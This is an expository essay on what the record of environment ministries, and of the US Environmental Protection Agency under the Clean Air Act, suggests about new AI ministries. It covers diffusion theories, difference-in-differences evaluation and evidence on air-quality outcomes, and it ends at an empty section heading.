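# What the record of environment and digital ministries predicts about AI ministries

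## What a new ministry can and cannot add to oversight

A *ministry* is a department of central government headed by a minister, who usually sits in cabinet. Britain and the United States call it a "department". Ministries for finance and war are centuries old, but most countries have set up an environment ministry since the late 1960s. Many have since added one for climate or digital affairs, and a few, including Kazakhstan, now have one for artificial intelligence. Political scientists call the spread of an institution from country to country *diffusion*. It can happen through pressure, aid, learning or imitation, so the popularity of a ministry is weak evidence that it works.

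British officials use *machinery of government* for the division of functions, staff and powers among public bodies, and for changes to that division. Governments often make such changes when a new problem becomes pressing. It is less clear that the changes improve *oversight*, which means finding out what firms or other public bodies are doing, setting binding limits on it, and enforcing those limits.

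Agencies do much of the work of oversight. An *agency* is a public body that carries out or enforces rules, often at some distance from ministers, such as a food inspectorate or a nuclear safety regulator. By the early 2000s, according to the OECD's *Distributed Public Governance*, bodies outside the core ministries accounted for more than half of public employment and central spending in many countries. The usual reasons for the distance include managerial freedom, continuity of policy and protection from political interference, according to the OECD's *Background Note* (2001). Regulators are also kept separate to maintain public confidence, because people more readily accept a ruling as impartial when no minister made it, according to the OECD's *Organisation of public administration* (2021). Creating a ministry therefore does not necessarily add inspectors, and a country can hire more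 inspectors without one.

### What a minister controls

A cabinet seat lets a minister contest other ministers' proposals before they become government policy. An official in the industry ministry may know more about a pollutant than anyone in cabinet and still have no say there. The seat usually comes with a budget line (money that parliament votes for the ministry and that its minister can spend without asking a colleague), a staff of civil servants, and the right to propose laws. The minister also has influence over bodies below the ministry. In the Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy counted at least 950 arm's-length bodies reporting to British departments.

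Appointments can matter as much as formal structure. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sues employers over discrimination. When President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel there in 1981, the number of lawsuits fell almost at once, and it rose just as abruptly when the counsel left (Carrigan and Poole, *Structuring Regulators*, 2015).

Few ministers hold a veto over other ministries. Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) describes a range of ways one public body can check another, from the "agency as lobbyist", which can only comment on a decision, to the "agency as regulator", which can stop it. The US Fish and Wildlife Service can stop another federal agency's plans if they would drive an endangered species to extinction, and private citizens can sue to enforce that power. Biber expects the regulator model to be better at securing a minimum standard but to lead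 to more litigation.

A new ministry with a wide remit and no veto is a lobbyist in Biber's sense. Britain's Department for Exiting the European Union was in roughly that position. In Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach*, Patrick Diamond and Vijay Luthra argue that it struggled because an ordinary department cannot direct its peers. They argue that anything that affects the whole of government belongs at the centre, with the prime minister's authority behind it.

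### The case for a dedicated ministry

Julian Limberg, Yves Steinebach and Jacob Nyrup argue in King's College London's *Dedicated climate ministry helps deliver emissions cuts* (2024) that when the energy, transport and industry ministries each hold a piece of climate policy, nobody in particular is responsible if emissions rise. A single ministry makes clear who has to act, and its minister can press colleagues to do their share.

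Dividing responsibility among ministries also helps lobbyists. *Pigou in the 21st Century*, an essay on environmental economics, points out that each sector lobbies its own ministry. The essay links the resulting lack of coordination to gaps in carbon pricing. The European Union's emissions trading scheme, for example, covered power, industry and aviation but left out farming, transport and buildings. A ministry that isn't tied to one industry might be harder for any one lobby to win over.

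A new ministry can also bring experts together. A British committee under Lord Haldane recommended in 1918 that each ministry should run one service, such as education or health, for everybody, because specialised officials would do the work better. Ten specialists in a technical subject can form a team and check one another's reasoning if they work in the same building, which is hard to do when they are spread over five ministries.

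White and Dunleavy sensibly point out that prime ministers can often deal with a new issue through a cabinet committee, a pooled budget or a task force. They see a case for a full department only when those have fallen short and the issue looks permanent.

### The case against

White and Dunleavy put the first-year cost of a wholly new British department at £15 million or more, which they call trivial beside the running costs of central government. *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) reports a later estimate that lost productivity can bring the total to £34 million. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions cost almost £175 million, much of it to level up the pay of staff from different departments.

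Time is the more serious problem. White and Dunleavy found that a new department needs at least two years to settle and three or more before the expected benefits start to appear. Many begin with too little preparation. The team that set up Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change had one night to prepare. Some departments do not last that long. The Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills opened in 2007 and closed within two years, so the country went through the upheaval with little chance of seeing the benefits.

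Haldane's specialised ministry also has drawbacks. Lord Turnbull, a former head of the British civil service quoted by White and Dunleavy, thought the model "tainted by siloism and producer capture". A silo is a ministry that keeps to its own subject and that other ministries feel free to ignore. Producer capture means officials come to serve the industry they deal with every day, and Turnbull's worst example was the old Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food.

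Sometimes a ministry is close to industry by design. It may have a *promotional mandate*, which is a duty to help an industry or technology grow, and also a duty to limit its harms. Japan's nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power, and after the Fukushima meltdown of 2011 critics blamed that arrangement for weak regulation. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same target at once. Staff in that position were less sure of their priorities.

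Splitting the two duties is the obvious remedy, but Carrigan warns that it can produce failures of coordination. Outsiders can also misread the conflict between the duties. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, commentators said that the US offshore oil regulator had become lenient because it kept some of the fees it collected from oil companies. Carrigan and Poole note that those fees came from leases that were not yet producing oil. If anything, the regulator stood to gain by refusing permission to drill.

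### Four questions to ask of any new ministry

Carrigan and Poole reviewed a large body of research on regulators and concluded that structure matters but does not fully determine performance, because management matters too. Arguments about organisation charts therefore will not settle what a new ministry would add to oversight, so we need to look at the record of actual ministries. Four questions help in interpreting that record.

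*Whose powers did the new body overlap?* *Mandate overlap* occurs when two or more public bodies hold powers over the same matter, so that responsibility is shared, disputed or unclear. For example, if a data ministry and a consumer agency can both fine a shop for leaking its customer list, each may wait for the other to act. Haldane thought some overlap inevitable. It need not be wasteful, since a second body may catch what the first one missed. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*, by the US government's auditor, the GAO, uses "duplication" only for bodies that do the same work for the same people. The useful evidence is who signs the permits, who sends the inspectors, and who wins when two ministries disagree.

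*Budget capture* occurs when a new body's money and attention go mainly to one part of its remit, or to the interests it funds, leaving little for oversight. For example, a digital ministry might spend 95 of its 100 million on broadband grants and keep only three inspectors to cover all the country's online platforms. This can happen without corruption. Biber argues that agencies neglect hard-to-measure goals that interfere with easily measured ones. The ministry in this example can count the kilometres of cable laid, but it has no direct way to count the harms its inspectors prevented.

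*Symbolic adoption* means creating a body for the signal it sends, without the powers, staff or money to act. For example, a president might announce a Ministry of the Oceans on World Oceans Day and give it only a logo, a minister and four staff on loan. In 2001 the OECD found something similar in some countries, which had turned old departments into "agencies" without giving them the managerial freedom the word implies. In Britain most reorganisations are rushed through to send a political signal or reward allies, according to the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments*. A ministry created for such reasons can still be worthwhile. White and Dunleavy thought the energy and climate department made a great deal of administrative sense, even though it was prepared in one night. A better test than motive is whether the body can demand information, impose a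 penalty or block a decision, and whether it has the people to do so.

*What changed in the world because of it?* This is the hardest question to answer and the one that counts most.

### Why outcomes, and how to measure them

The number of strategies, bills and action plans a ministry produces is an unreliable measure of its effect on outcomes such as air quality. These outputs are easy to count, but they are entirely within the ministry's control, so even a ministry with no real powers can score well. *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that China had adopted more than 245 climate policies by 2022, second only to the United States, and that its emissions were still rising. Across the 43 countries studied, however, a larger stock of policies was associated with faster falls in emissions per unit of economic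 output, and China's own emissions fell on that measure. Counting policies can also miss a real effect. Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup found that emissions dropped after countries created climate ministries, with no significant increase in the number of climate policies.

Ministries are only one cause of outcomes such as emissions. *Greener governments* (Leinaweaver and Thomson, 2015) points out that emissions also depend on what citizens and industries do. A recession can reduce emissions, and so can a cheap alternative to coal. Crediting a ministry with a change therefore requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

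*Difference-in-differences* is a common method that compares the change over time in places that adopted something with the change in places that did not. In an invented example, one country, Arland, creates an environment ministry in 2010, and another, Borland, never does. The figures are kilograms of sulphur dioxide per person per year.

| | 2009 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arland (new ministry) | 50 | 35 | −15 |
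| Borland (no ministry) | 40 | 32 | −8 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −7 |

Arland's minister will claim the whole fall of 15. A critic will reply that in 2014 Arland was still dirtier than Borland. Both comparisons mislead. Pollution fell by 8 in Borland with no ministry at all, so the best guess is that Arland would have seen a fall of 8 anyway, and the estimated effect of the ministry is the remaining 7:

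(35 − 50) − (32 − 40) = −15 + 8 = −7

The comparison depends on that guess, which statisticians call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe Arland without its ministry, but researchers can compare the two countries in earlier years. If pollution fell by 8 in both between 2004 and 2009, the guess looks reasonable. If it fell by 15 in Arland and 8 in the other country, the gap of 7 predates the ministry, which deserves no credit for it.

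*Selection* is a further difficulty, because countries do not create ministries at random. Arland's voters may have become more concerned about the environment and elected a government that created the ministry and taxed coal in the same year. The tax alone might then explain the fall in pollution. Or a smog disaster in an unusually bad year may have prompted the government to create the ministry, and pollution would have fallen afterwards anyway. Selection can also make ministries look less effective than they are, if governments create them as a substitute for painful measures. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between countries, such as Arland's dirtier starting point, but not the effects of other events that happened only in Arland at about the same time.

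Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup used this method in *Dedicated climate ministries help to reduce carbon emissions*. They found that in the five years before a ministry's creation, average emissions in the countries that would get one did not differ significantly from those elsewhere. That is good evidence against an older trend, but a coal tax introduced in the same year as the ministry could still explain the lower emissions. The method also works best with many countries and several years of data before and after a ministry's creation. The existing AI ministries are too few and too young, so for now the evidence on them has to come mostly from their powers, budgets and enforcement records.

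## The worldwide spread of environment ministries since the 1960s

Environment ministries are old and numerous enough to show how a new kind of ministry spreads. Sweden set up a national environment agency in 1967. Fifty years later, 164 countries had a cabinet-level body responsible for environmental protection, according to IISD's *Environmental laws impeded by lack of enforcement, first-ever global assessment finds*. No international law required them to create one.

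That popularity is stronger evidence for environment ministries if many of the 164 governments studied their own pollution first, rather than copying a few early adopters or trying to look like modern states.

### What the counts include

*The international sources of policy convergence* (Busch and Jörgens, 2005) lists the founding dates of environment ministries in 43 countries, 25 of them industrialised and 18 in Central and Eastern Europe. A ministry counted if it covered the whole country and a government or parliament had formally decided to create it. Ministries could differ in design, including size. By 2003 every country on the list had one except the United States, which has an agency with ministerial powers.

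The Quality of Government (QoG) Institute's variable *Environmental ministry establishment* extends these data to most of the world for the years 1960 to 2010. It equals 1 in the year a country establishes a national environment ministry and 0 in every other year. It doesn't record the ministry's size or whether a later government closes it or merges it with another.

Busch and Jörgens separately counted environmental agencies, which do research, collect data, inform the public and advise ministries. These agencies spread more slowly than ministries. They were created in 18 of 25 industrialised countries, but in only 8 of 18 countries in Central and Eastern Europe. The other ten had an environment minister but no specialised body to measure the environment. Some of those ministries presumably did the measuring themselves. Still, oversight begins with measurement, and ministries spread further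 than the agencies that specialise in it.

### Two waves and two conferences

*The diffusion of environmental policy innovations* (Kern, Jörgens and Jänicke, 2001) counts both environment ministries and environment agencies, which makes sense because governments treated them as alternatives in the early years. Britain and the United States followed Sweden in 1970. Nine more industrial countries followed in 1971: Japan, East Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, France, Portugal, Switzerland, Australia and Canada. By 1977, a ministry or agency existed in 23 industrial countries, over two-thirds of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and in 5 socialist ones. The spread then slowed until a second wave began in the late 1980s. In 1996, Spain became the last OECD member to create a ministry or agency.

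Each wave coincided with a large United Nations conference. The first, the Conference on the Human Environment, met in Stockholm in 1972. Principle 17 of its non-binding declaration called on states to entrust "appropriate institutions" with managing their environmental resources. The second met in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and its action plan, Agenda 21, also non-binding, asked governments to expand their institutions for environmental protection.

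Twelve countries had already created environment ministries before the 1972 Stockholm conference, so its declaration cannot have prompted them. Kern and colleagues give more weight to the preparations. Governments had known about the conference for some years, and smaller international meetings on the subject began in 1968. Busch and Jörgens explain that preparing for a conference might lead to a new ministry because a government has to work out its national interest and send somebody competent to defend it. After 1972, governments also had permanent forums to attend, including the OECD's environment committee and the new UN Environment Programme.

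Busch and Jörgens concede that coincidence in time does not prove that governments influenced one another. Their main argument is that independent responses to domestic problems would explain the timing less well. Pollution had been on political agendas for decades and did not suddenly intensify in the early 1970s or the early 1990s, so such responses should not have bunched together in those years.

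That argument is incomplete, because public concern can surge when pollution does not. Mol (2016), in *The environmental nation state in decline*, attributes the first wave partly to wide public protest and new environmental campaign groups. If voters in a dozen rich countries became worried at about the same time, their governments might all have acted then without copying anyone.

Some cases are hard to explain that way, however. Portugal created its agency in 1971, when it was still a dictatorship and the environment played hardly any role in its politics. In West Germany, according to a history that Kern and colleagues cite, the new institutions of the early 1970s came from a reform-minded government looking for new topics, not from public opinion or an acute crisis. German officials visited the US Environmental Protection Agency in spring 1973 to collect ideas, and their own federal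 agency opened in 1974.

The German visit is better evidence of copying than similar founding dates are. The American agency was then little more than two years old, so the visitors could learn how it was organised but little about whether it had made the air cleaner.

### Why a few early adopters matter so much

Kern and colleagues explain the speed of the first wave with a model that sociologists first used for strikes and riots. Each participant has a threshold, which is how many others must act before they will. One worker joins a strike when a tenth of the workforce is out, and another waits for nine-tenths.

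Suppose that one of ten governments will create a ministry on its own, a second will follow once one other country has acted, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. Eventually all ten will have a ministry. But if the second government also waits for two others, the process stops after the first, even though the other nine governments have the same preferences as before. A small difference in one government's caution can therefore determine whether all ten create a ministry or only one does, and that difference need not have anything to do with whether the ministry works.

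Kern and colleagues argue that large, populous and economically leading countries have the decisive influence on whether an idea spreads, and that this one would probably not have spread so fast if Sweden had been alone in adopting it. Britain and the United States supplied the models before the Stockholm conference, and most governments chose the British one, a full ministerial department. Other countries can start to learn from a small country, but its idea usually spreads widely only after a large country takes it up.

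### Money and reputation

Busch and Jörgens distinguish three ways a policy can cross borders. States can agree on it in a treaty, a stronger party can impose it, or governments can copy it voluntarily. Busch and Jörgens call only voluntary copying diffusion, and they found no sign of treaties or imposition in the spread of environment ministries. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) studied environmental policy in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000 and found a larger role for binding agreements, alongside communication between governments. Ministries may therefore be unusual in how far they spread without any obligation.

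National environmental plans are a useful comparison because governments had both financial and reputational reasons to adopt them. From 1992 the World Bank required borrowers to prepare an environmental action plan, and other donors made similar demands. By 2003 all 18 countries in Central and Eastern Europe had one. The UN General Assembly asked every member to complete a sustainable development strategy by 2002 but did not make loans depend on it, and only 10 of the 18 complied. Busch and Jörgens conclude that most of these governments put money ahead of reputation when they had to choose.

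Environment ministries seem to be an exception. Eleven of the 18 countries created one within their first three years of sovereignty, when they were short of money and administrators and had economies to rebuild. Busch and Jörgens interpret this as a signal to the rest of the world, because responsible states were by then expected to have an environment ministry.

Environment ministries may also have spread because they were easy to add. A new state has to put together an entire cabinet anyway, so one more ministry takes little extra effort. Kern and colleagues make a similar observation about older states, where governments normally deal with a new subject by adding a department, which leaves the others mostly undisturbed. An environment ministry could therefore be popular because it threatened few people at home as well as because it looked good abroad.

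### Democratic transition and foreign influence

In *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) use worldwide data from 1960 to 2009 to try to explain why some governments respond to foreign influence and others do not. They consider three channels of influence. Foreign governments and organisations can apply pressure, for instance by making a country without a ministry look backward. They can also help build capacity with money and expertise. Finally, governments can learn from what others have tried. Aklin and Urpelainen argue that domestic conditions determine how sensitive a country is to each channel.

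They tested this with statistical models of adoption over time. Models of this kind typically take every country that does not yet have a ministry and estimate its chance of creating one in a given year. The important term is an interaction, which measures whether one influence becomes stronger in the presence of another. The following yearly chances are invented:

| | Little international attention | Much international attention |
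|---|---|---|
| Stable regime | 2% | 3% |
| Democratic transition | 3% | 10% |

International attention adds one percentage point in the stable country and seven in the democratising one. This six-point difference is the interaction. Aklin and Urpelainen found a broadly similar pattern, in which countries have strong incentives to create an environment ministry when they are becoming democratic and environmental problems are prominent internationally.

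International prominence is difficult to measure, so a working paper that preceded the article used yearly flows of environmental aid, averaged over three years. *Credible Commitments and Environmental Aid* (2010), a post by AidData, the research group that supplied the aid figures, reports that democratisation and higher aid each made a new ministry more likely, and that the two reinforced each other.

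Aid may reflect how much the world cares about the environment, but it is an awkward measure of that attention because it can also pay for a ministry directly. Donors might also choose countries that are already planning new institutions. AidData mentions a surprising earlier finding that countries which had joined more environmental treaties received less environmental aid, and suggests that donors send money to build up capacity where it is low. If donors favour countries that have just opened up politically, aid and new ministries will be correlated even if international attention has no effect of its own.

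The timing of events in Europe makes the influences harder to separate. Communist governments began to fall in 1989, new states appeared over the next few years, and the Rio conference met in 1992. Democratisation, state-building and international attention peaked together, and any of them could explain much of the second wave.

The theory fits the first wave less well. Sweden, Britain and the United States were long-established democracies, and Portugal acted three years before its dictatorship fell. These exceptions suggest that the two waves had different causes, though they are too few to refute a statistical tendency. Rich democracies seem to have responded to domestic concern and followed one another's example. Many of the later adopters were changing regimes, and some had foreign help.

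### World society and the problem of empty form

Meyer, Frank and colleagues (1997), in *The Structuring of a World Environmental Regime, 1870–1990*, start from the international level. They belong to a school of sociology usually called world society theory, which holds that states take much of their structure from shared models of what a modern state should look like. They use "world environmental regime" to mean a loose collection of international organisations, understandings and assumptions about how human society relates to nature.

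The order of events is central to Meyer and colleagues' case. Science and international associations, especially around the United Nations, built the international environmental regime over a century, and they argue that individual states took up environmental concerns only very late. The number of intergovernmental environmental organisations grew from one in 1945 to 113 in 1990, although the later figure includes bodies meant to exploit natural resources more efficiently. Meyer and colleagues even claim that national ministries arise only when there are enough international conferences and organisations for ministers to attend.

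If a government creates a ministry because proper states have one, it takes the ministry's form from abroad, and the ministry's powers may not suit domestic problems, or it may have no powers at all. Sociologists call the resulting gap between formal structure and daily practice "decoupling". It can happen when a government adopts a ministry as a symbol, or when a sincere government copies an organisation it cannot afford to run.

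Plenty of evidence shows such a gap. The UN report that gave the figure of 164 countries also counted 176 with framework environmental laws, and its main conclusion was that weak enforcement makes those laws less effective. The Environmental Law Institute, whose researchers drafted the report, describes a "gap between environmental laws on the books and in practice".

Rich countries have a related problem, since a ministry can outlive much of its staff. Mol collected employment figures for national environmental bodies in OECD countries, including these:

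| Body | Earlier staff | Later staff |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, environment ministry (Defra) | 7,000 (2002) | 2,100 (2014) |
| Netherlands, environment directorate | 1,000 (early 1990s) | 300 (2014) |
| Canada, environment ministry | about 10,000 (1991) | 6,400 (2014) |
| Germany, environment ministry | over 800 (1993) | under 700 (2013) |
| Germany, federal environment agency | 1,000 (2004) | 1,500 (2014) |
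| New Zealand, environment ministry | 115 (1991) | 270 (2013) |
| United States, Environmental Protection Agency | 17,910 (1995) | 18,740 (2010) |

A list of when ministries were founded shows no change in Britain or the Netherlands over the period. The table needs to be read with care, though, because comparing two dates can miss large changes between them. Canada's staff, for example, fell below 5,000 in the late 1990s, rose to about 7,000 by 2010 and then fell again. Germany's agency grew while its ministry shrank, so the country may not have lost any capacity for oversight.

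The effect of the cuts is also unclear. Mol used a World Economic Forum survey in which business leaders rated environmental regulation and enforcement from 1 (lax) to 7 (stringent). Countries with falling staff numbers scored 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than countries with steady numbers. But this gap existed throughout the period, and the OECD average hardly moved between 2004 and 2014. Countries that care less about enforcement may have been more willing to cut staff. Mol adds that other authorities, including private ones, took over some of the work, and thinks it is too early to say how well they did it.

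### Do copied structures do anything?

The world society theorists Evan Schofer and Ann Hironaka, two of Meyer's co-authors, answered the charge of emptiness by studying outcomes in *The Effects of World Society on Environmental Protection Outcomes* (2005). They argued that international institutions cause change when they are well organised, reach people at many levels of society and last a long time. They reported that the growth of the world environmental regime was associated with lower emissions of carbon dioxide and of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer.

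The CFC result is weak evidence for ministries in particular. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs in a binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, so emissions could have fallen for reasons that had little to do with whether a country had an environment ministry.

Hironaka later developed the argument in *Greening the Globe* into what she calls a "bee-swarm" model. International institutions can rarely force change directly, but they can set agendas, strengthen environmental campaigners and spread new norms, and many such small influences may add up. On this view, even a weak ministry can be worth having. If campaigners ask about a polluted river, an environment minister will find it harder than an industry minister would to say that it is someone else's responsibility.

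*Outcomes of global environmentalism* (2012) looked for such effects in farming, where international rules are looser than for CFCs. It compared chemical fertiliser and pesticide use across countries and over time, and found that use was lower overall in countries with stronger ties to world culture. The size of the effect depended on a country's position in the world economy. So a structure that has real consequences in one group of countries may have fewer in another.

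Both tests measure a country's exposure to the whole international environmental movement, of which its ministry is only a small part. Scientists, campaigners, aid or treaties might have produced the effects. The tests are evidence against the claim that global environmentalism is purely ceremonial, but they do not isolate a ministry's contribution. The narrower comparisons of countries before and after they created climate ministries are therefore more useful here.

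### What this implies for a new kind of ministry

If governments create ministries in response to harm, the worst-affected countries should act first, and many countries should act at the same time only when the harm grows everywhere at once. World society theory predicts clusters of new ministries around international conferences, with well-connected states acting first and new states creating a ministry almost as soon as they are founded. Kern and colleagues would expect a jump in the number of new ministries after one or two large countries act. Aklin and Urpelainen would expect countries in democratic transition to respond most strongly when international attention is high. The record of environment ministries fits the theories of copying better than the theory that governments respond to harm, although domestic concern clearly played a part in the early 1970s.

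A burst of new ministries around a summit therefore mostly reflects the influence of the summit. In the first wave, the nine countries that acted in 1971 were following models from the previous year, too early to see the results of Britain's reorganisation. White and Dunleavy estimated that the benefits of reorganising British departments take three years or more to appear.

The number of adopters is also weaker evidence that environment ministries are worth having if governments copied one another. If each government judges correctly six times out of ten whether a ministry is worth having, a single adoption multiplies the odds that it is by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Twelve independent adoptions would multiply the odds by 1.5^12, or about 130. But if eleven of the twelve governments copied the first without checking, all twelve adoptions together would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The factor for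 the first twelve environmental bodies lies somewhere between these two figures, and nobody knows exactly where.

Kern and colleagues expect a policy to spread faster when it needs only small changes to existing institutions, and more slowly when the damage it addresses is gradual, the polluters have high social standing and no standard technical solution exists. A ministry that takes no powers from other ministries is easier to copy than one that can stop a power station, so rapid spread may partly reflect how little the new ministry changes. Later adopters deserve the most scrutiny because they also face pressure to conform.

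Governments sometimes adopt a policy because they expect other governments to adopt it. In the late 1990s the European Commission wanted member states to promote renewable electricity through quotas, which require producers to supply a minimum share from renewable sources. Denmark had been paying renewable producers a guaranteed price, but according to Busch and Jörgens it decided to switch because it expected quotas to become the European standard. Germany and Spain resisted, and the 2001 directive let each country choose. Ten countries had introduced quotas by 2003, but that count overstates how many governments chose them on their merits, because it includes Denmark, which had wrongly predicted what its neighbours would do.

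## The United States Environmental Protection Agency

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets and enforces most federal limits on pollution in the United States. The president appoints its head, the administrator, with the Senate's consent. No ministry oversees it, so it combines work that many countries divide between a ministry and an inspectorate. It opened in December 1970 and had a powerful new law to enforce by the end of that month. That makes it an unusually favourable case for a new body, and the obvious American precedent for the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence.

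### An agency made of existing parts

In July 1970 President Nixon sent Congress a plan to combine the government's pollution offices into one agency. Nixon (1970), in *Special Message to the Congress About Reorganization Plans*, argued that separate offices for each medium could not control pollution that moves between air, water and land. For example, a factory that filters its smoke may produce more solid waste, which can then pollute a river.

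EPA's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970) gives the legal text. These were the main transfers:

| Previous home | What moved to the EPA | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | Registering and monitoring pesticides | Research on how well pesticides work |
| Department of Health, Education, and Welfare | Air pollution, solid waste, water hygiene, limits on pesticide residues in food | Removing contaminated food from sale, workplace safety |
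| Department of the Interior | Water pollution, one pesticide laboratory | General research on fish and wildlife |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Limits on radioactivity in the general environment | Enforcing those limits through nuclear licences |

EPA inherited staff, property and unspent money along with its powers. Between 1970 and 1972, its staff grew from 4,084 to 8,358 and its budget from $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion, according to the agency's budget table.

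The plan left some overlap between agencies' mandates. For example, the new agency would set the limit for pesticide residue on lettuce, but the Food and Drug Administration would remove from sale any lettuce that exceeded it.

Nixon admitted that creating the EPA broke his own rule against creating independent agencies. He argued that every existing department had a main mission, such as farming or transport, that influenced its view of pollution. A department that set pollution standards would also have to judge the work of other departments constantly, and they might reasonably doubt its impartiality.

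### Taking pesticides away from the farm department

The Department of Agriculture was the clearest example of the first problem. It registered pesticides, taught farmers how to use them, and ran large pest control programmes that relied on them. Under the plan, the EPA would take over licensing and weigh pesticides' effects on health and the environment before deciding. Agriculture would supply evidence on how well they worked.

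In 1972 the EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, banned nearly all remaining American uses of DDT, an insecticide that farmers then used mostly on cotton. The ban is what one would expect if separating promotion from regulation works. But the Department of Agriculture had already begun to cancel some uses in 1969, and environmental groups were suing for a wider ban, so the transfer of pesticide regulation to the EPA doesn't fully explain the ban.

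Reorganisation also created opposition to the EPA. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, a memoir by officials who worked on the first rules to remove lead from petrol, recalls that many experienced public health staff retired around the time of the move. Younger people replaced them, which caused resentment. The health department, which no longer ran the air programme, then opposed the lead rules and questioned whether the EPA had the authority to make them. The memoir suggests that it did so partly because it had lost responsibilities. The memoir gives only one side of the dispute, but its account fits the usual pattern when a new body takes over another's work.

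### How the Clean Air Act works

Nixon signed the Clean Air Act on 31 December 1970. Under the previous law, federal officials mainly marked out air quality regions, approved standards that states had written, and gave states money and advice. According to Resources for the Future, an economics research institute, the new Act shifted most of the focus from the states to the federal government and set specific targets and deadlines.

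For a factory, the system now works roughly as follows.

1. The EPA sets a national standard for the concentration of each of six common pollutants in outdoor air. The standard must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the courts do not let the agency consider cost when it sets one.
2. Each state writes a plan for meeting the standards. Counties where the air is too dirty are in "nonattainment", and the plan has to show how they will improve. If a plan is inadequate, the EPA can withhold federal highway money or write a plan itself.
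3. A company that wants to build a large plant needs a permit. In a nonattainment county, it must meet the strictest emission limits and offset its remaining pollution, usually by paying an existing plant to cut its own.
4. Inspectors visit the plant or check its records from a distance.
5. If they find a violation, the EPA can order the company to fix it, impose a fine, or ask the Justice Department to sue. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the worst cases.

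The Act also lets citizens sue polluters, and sue the government when it fails to perform its duties. An administrator who leaves a standard unchanged may therefore have to defend that decision in court.

The penalties can be large. Hino Motors, a Japanese truck maker, falsified emissions data for years and imported more than 105,000 engines that did not meet the rules. According to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026), the company agreed to a civil penalty of $525 million, and a court imposed a criminal fine of more than $521 million.

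Even so, firm deadlines can slip. The 1970 Act required new cars to emit 90% less of three pollutants by 1975. After several extensions, the final deadlines were 1983 for two of the pollutants and 1985 for the third.

### What happened to the air

*Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2022) reports that concentrations of the six common pollutants fell by an average of 69% between 1980 and 2019, while the economy nearly tripled. But cleaner technology and the decline of heavy industry would have removed some of that pollution anyway.

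The best evidence comes from comparing counties. The EPA imposes nonattainment status on counties that fail an air quality standard, and factories there face stricter rules than identical factories elsewhere. Economists can therefore use difference-in-differences to test whether air improved faster in those counties.

Henderson (1996) found that peak July levels of ozone, the main ingredient of smog, fell about 8% more in nonattainment counties (those designated as failing federal air quality standards) than in other counties. The study used readings from 643 monitors in 332 urban counties between 1977 and 1987. Greenstone (2004) found that sulphur dioxide fell 7 to 11% more in nonattainment counties in the early 1990s, but found no clear effect in the late 1970s, when data existed for only 62 counties.

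Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2009) found that a county's status had no average effect on levels of airborne particles, but that levels fell by 11 to 14% at the individual monitors that had recorded levels above the limit. Regulators apparently concentrated on the places with bad readings. Some of the improvement may also be the ordinary fall that follows an unusually dirty year.

These comparisons can understate or overstate what the Act achieved. Henderson found that ozone fell by 11 to 13% across all counties between 1977 and 1982, possibly because of national rules such as those for cars. Difference-in-differences subtracts that shared improvement, so it may miss part of the Act's effect. The comparisons can also overstate the national benefit, because companies can shift pollution to cleaner counties. Gibson (2019) found that plants within a kilometre of a monitor with particle readings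 above the legal limit cut their air emissions by 38%, but that emissions rose by 11% at plants the same firms owned in cleaner counties.

Gibson also found that extra water pollution offset 9% of the reduction in air emissions. Nixon had wanted a single agency partly to prevent this. An earlier study of iron and steel plants found no shift from air to water pollution, so the problem may depend on the industry. But putting the air and water offices in one agency did not eliminate it.

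### Health, costs and the agency's own estimates

Researchers have used the same county differences to study health. Isen, Rossin-Slater and Walker (2017) compared people born just before and just after the 1970 Act took effect, in counties that met the particle standard and counties that did not. They estimated that a 10% reduction in particles during a baby's first year raised earnings at around age 30 by about 1%. Bishop, Ketcham and Kuminoff (2019) followed older Americans from 2004 to 2013 and estimated that the Act prevented about 180,000 diagnoses of dementia. The EPA did not list preventing dementia among the possible benefits when it set its fine particle standard in 1997.

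In a well-known study, Chay and Greenstone (2003) linked nonattainment status to a fall in infant deaths between 1971 and 1972, but the finding is weaker than it looks. The EPA announced the particle standard only in April 1971, and states had until January 1972 to finish their plans. Aldy and colleagues therefore doubt that regulations under the Clean Air Act could have caused the drop in pollution that year.

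The Act's rules also reduced manufacturing employment in nonattainment counties, as Maureen Cropper, who co-wrote the review, noted in a Resources for the Future podcast. Counties that had met the ozone standard for three years gained about 6% more oil refineries and plastics plants, and 9% more organic chemical plants, than they otherwise would have. Some of the lost jobs presumably moved to these cleaner counties, so the national loss was smaller than the local one.

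Since 1990, Congress has required the EPA to add up the costs and benefits of the Clean Air Act. The agency's 1997 study put the benefits from 1970 to 1990 at about $22 trillion and the costs at about $0.5 trillion. Critics object that the EPA's overall studies credited the Act with every improvement in air quality after 1970, the same mistake Arland's minister made. But the estimated benefits are more than forty times the costs, so they could be far too high and still exceed them, and I see no serious case that the Act did more harm than good. Still, Aldy and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet calculate its total costs and benefits reliably.

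### Was it the agency or the Act?

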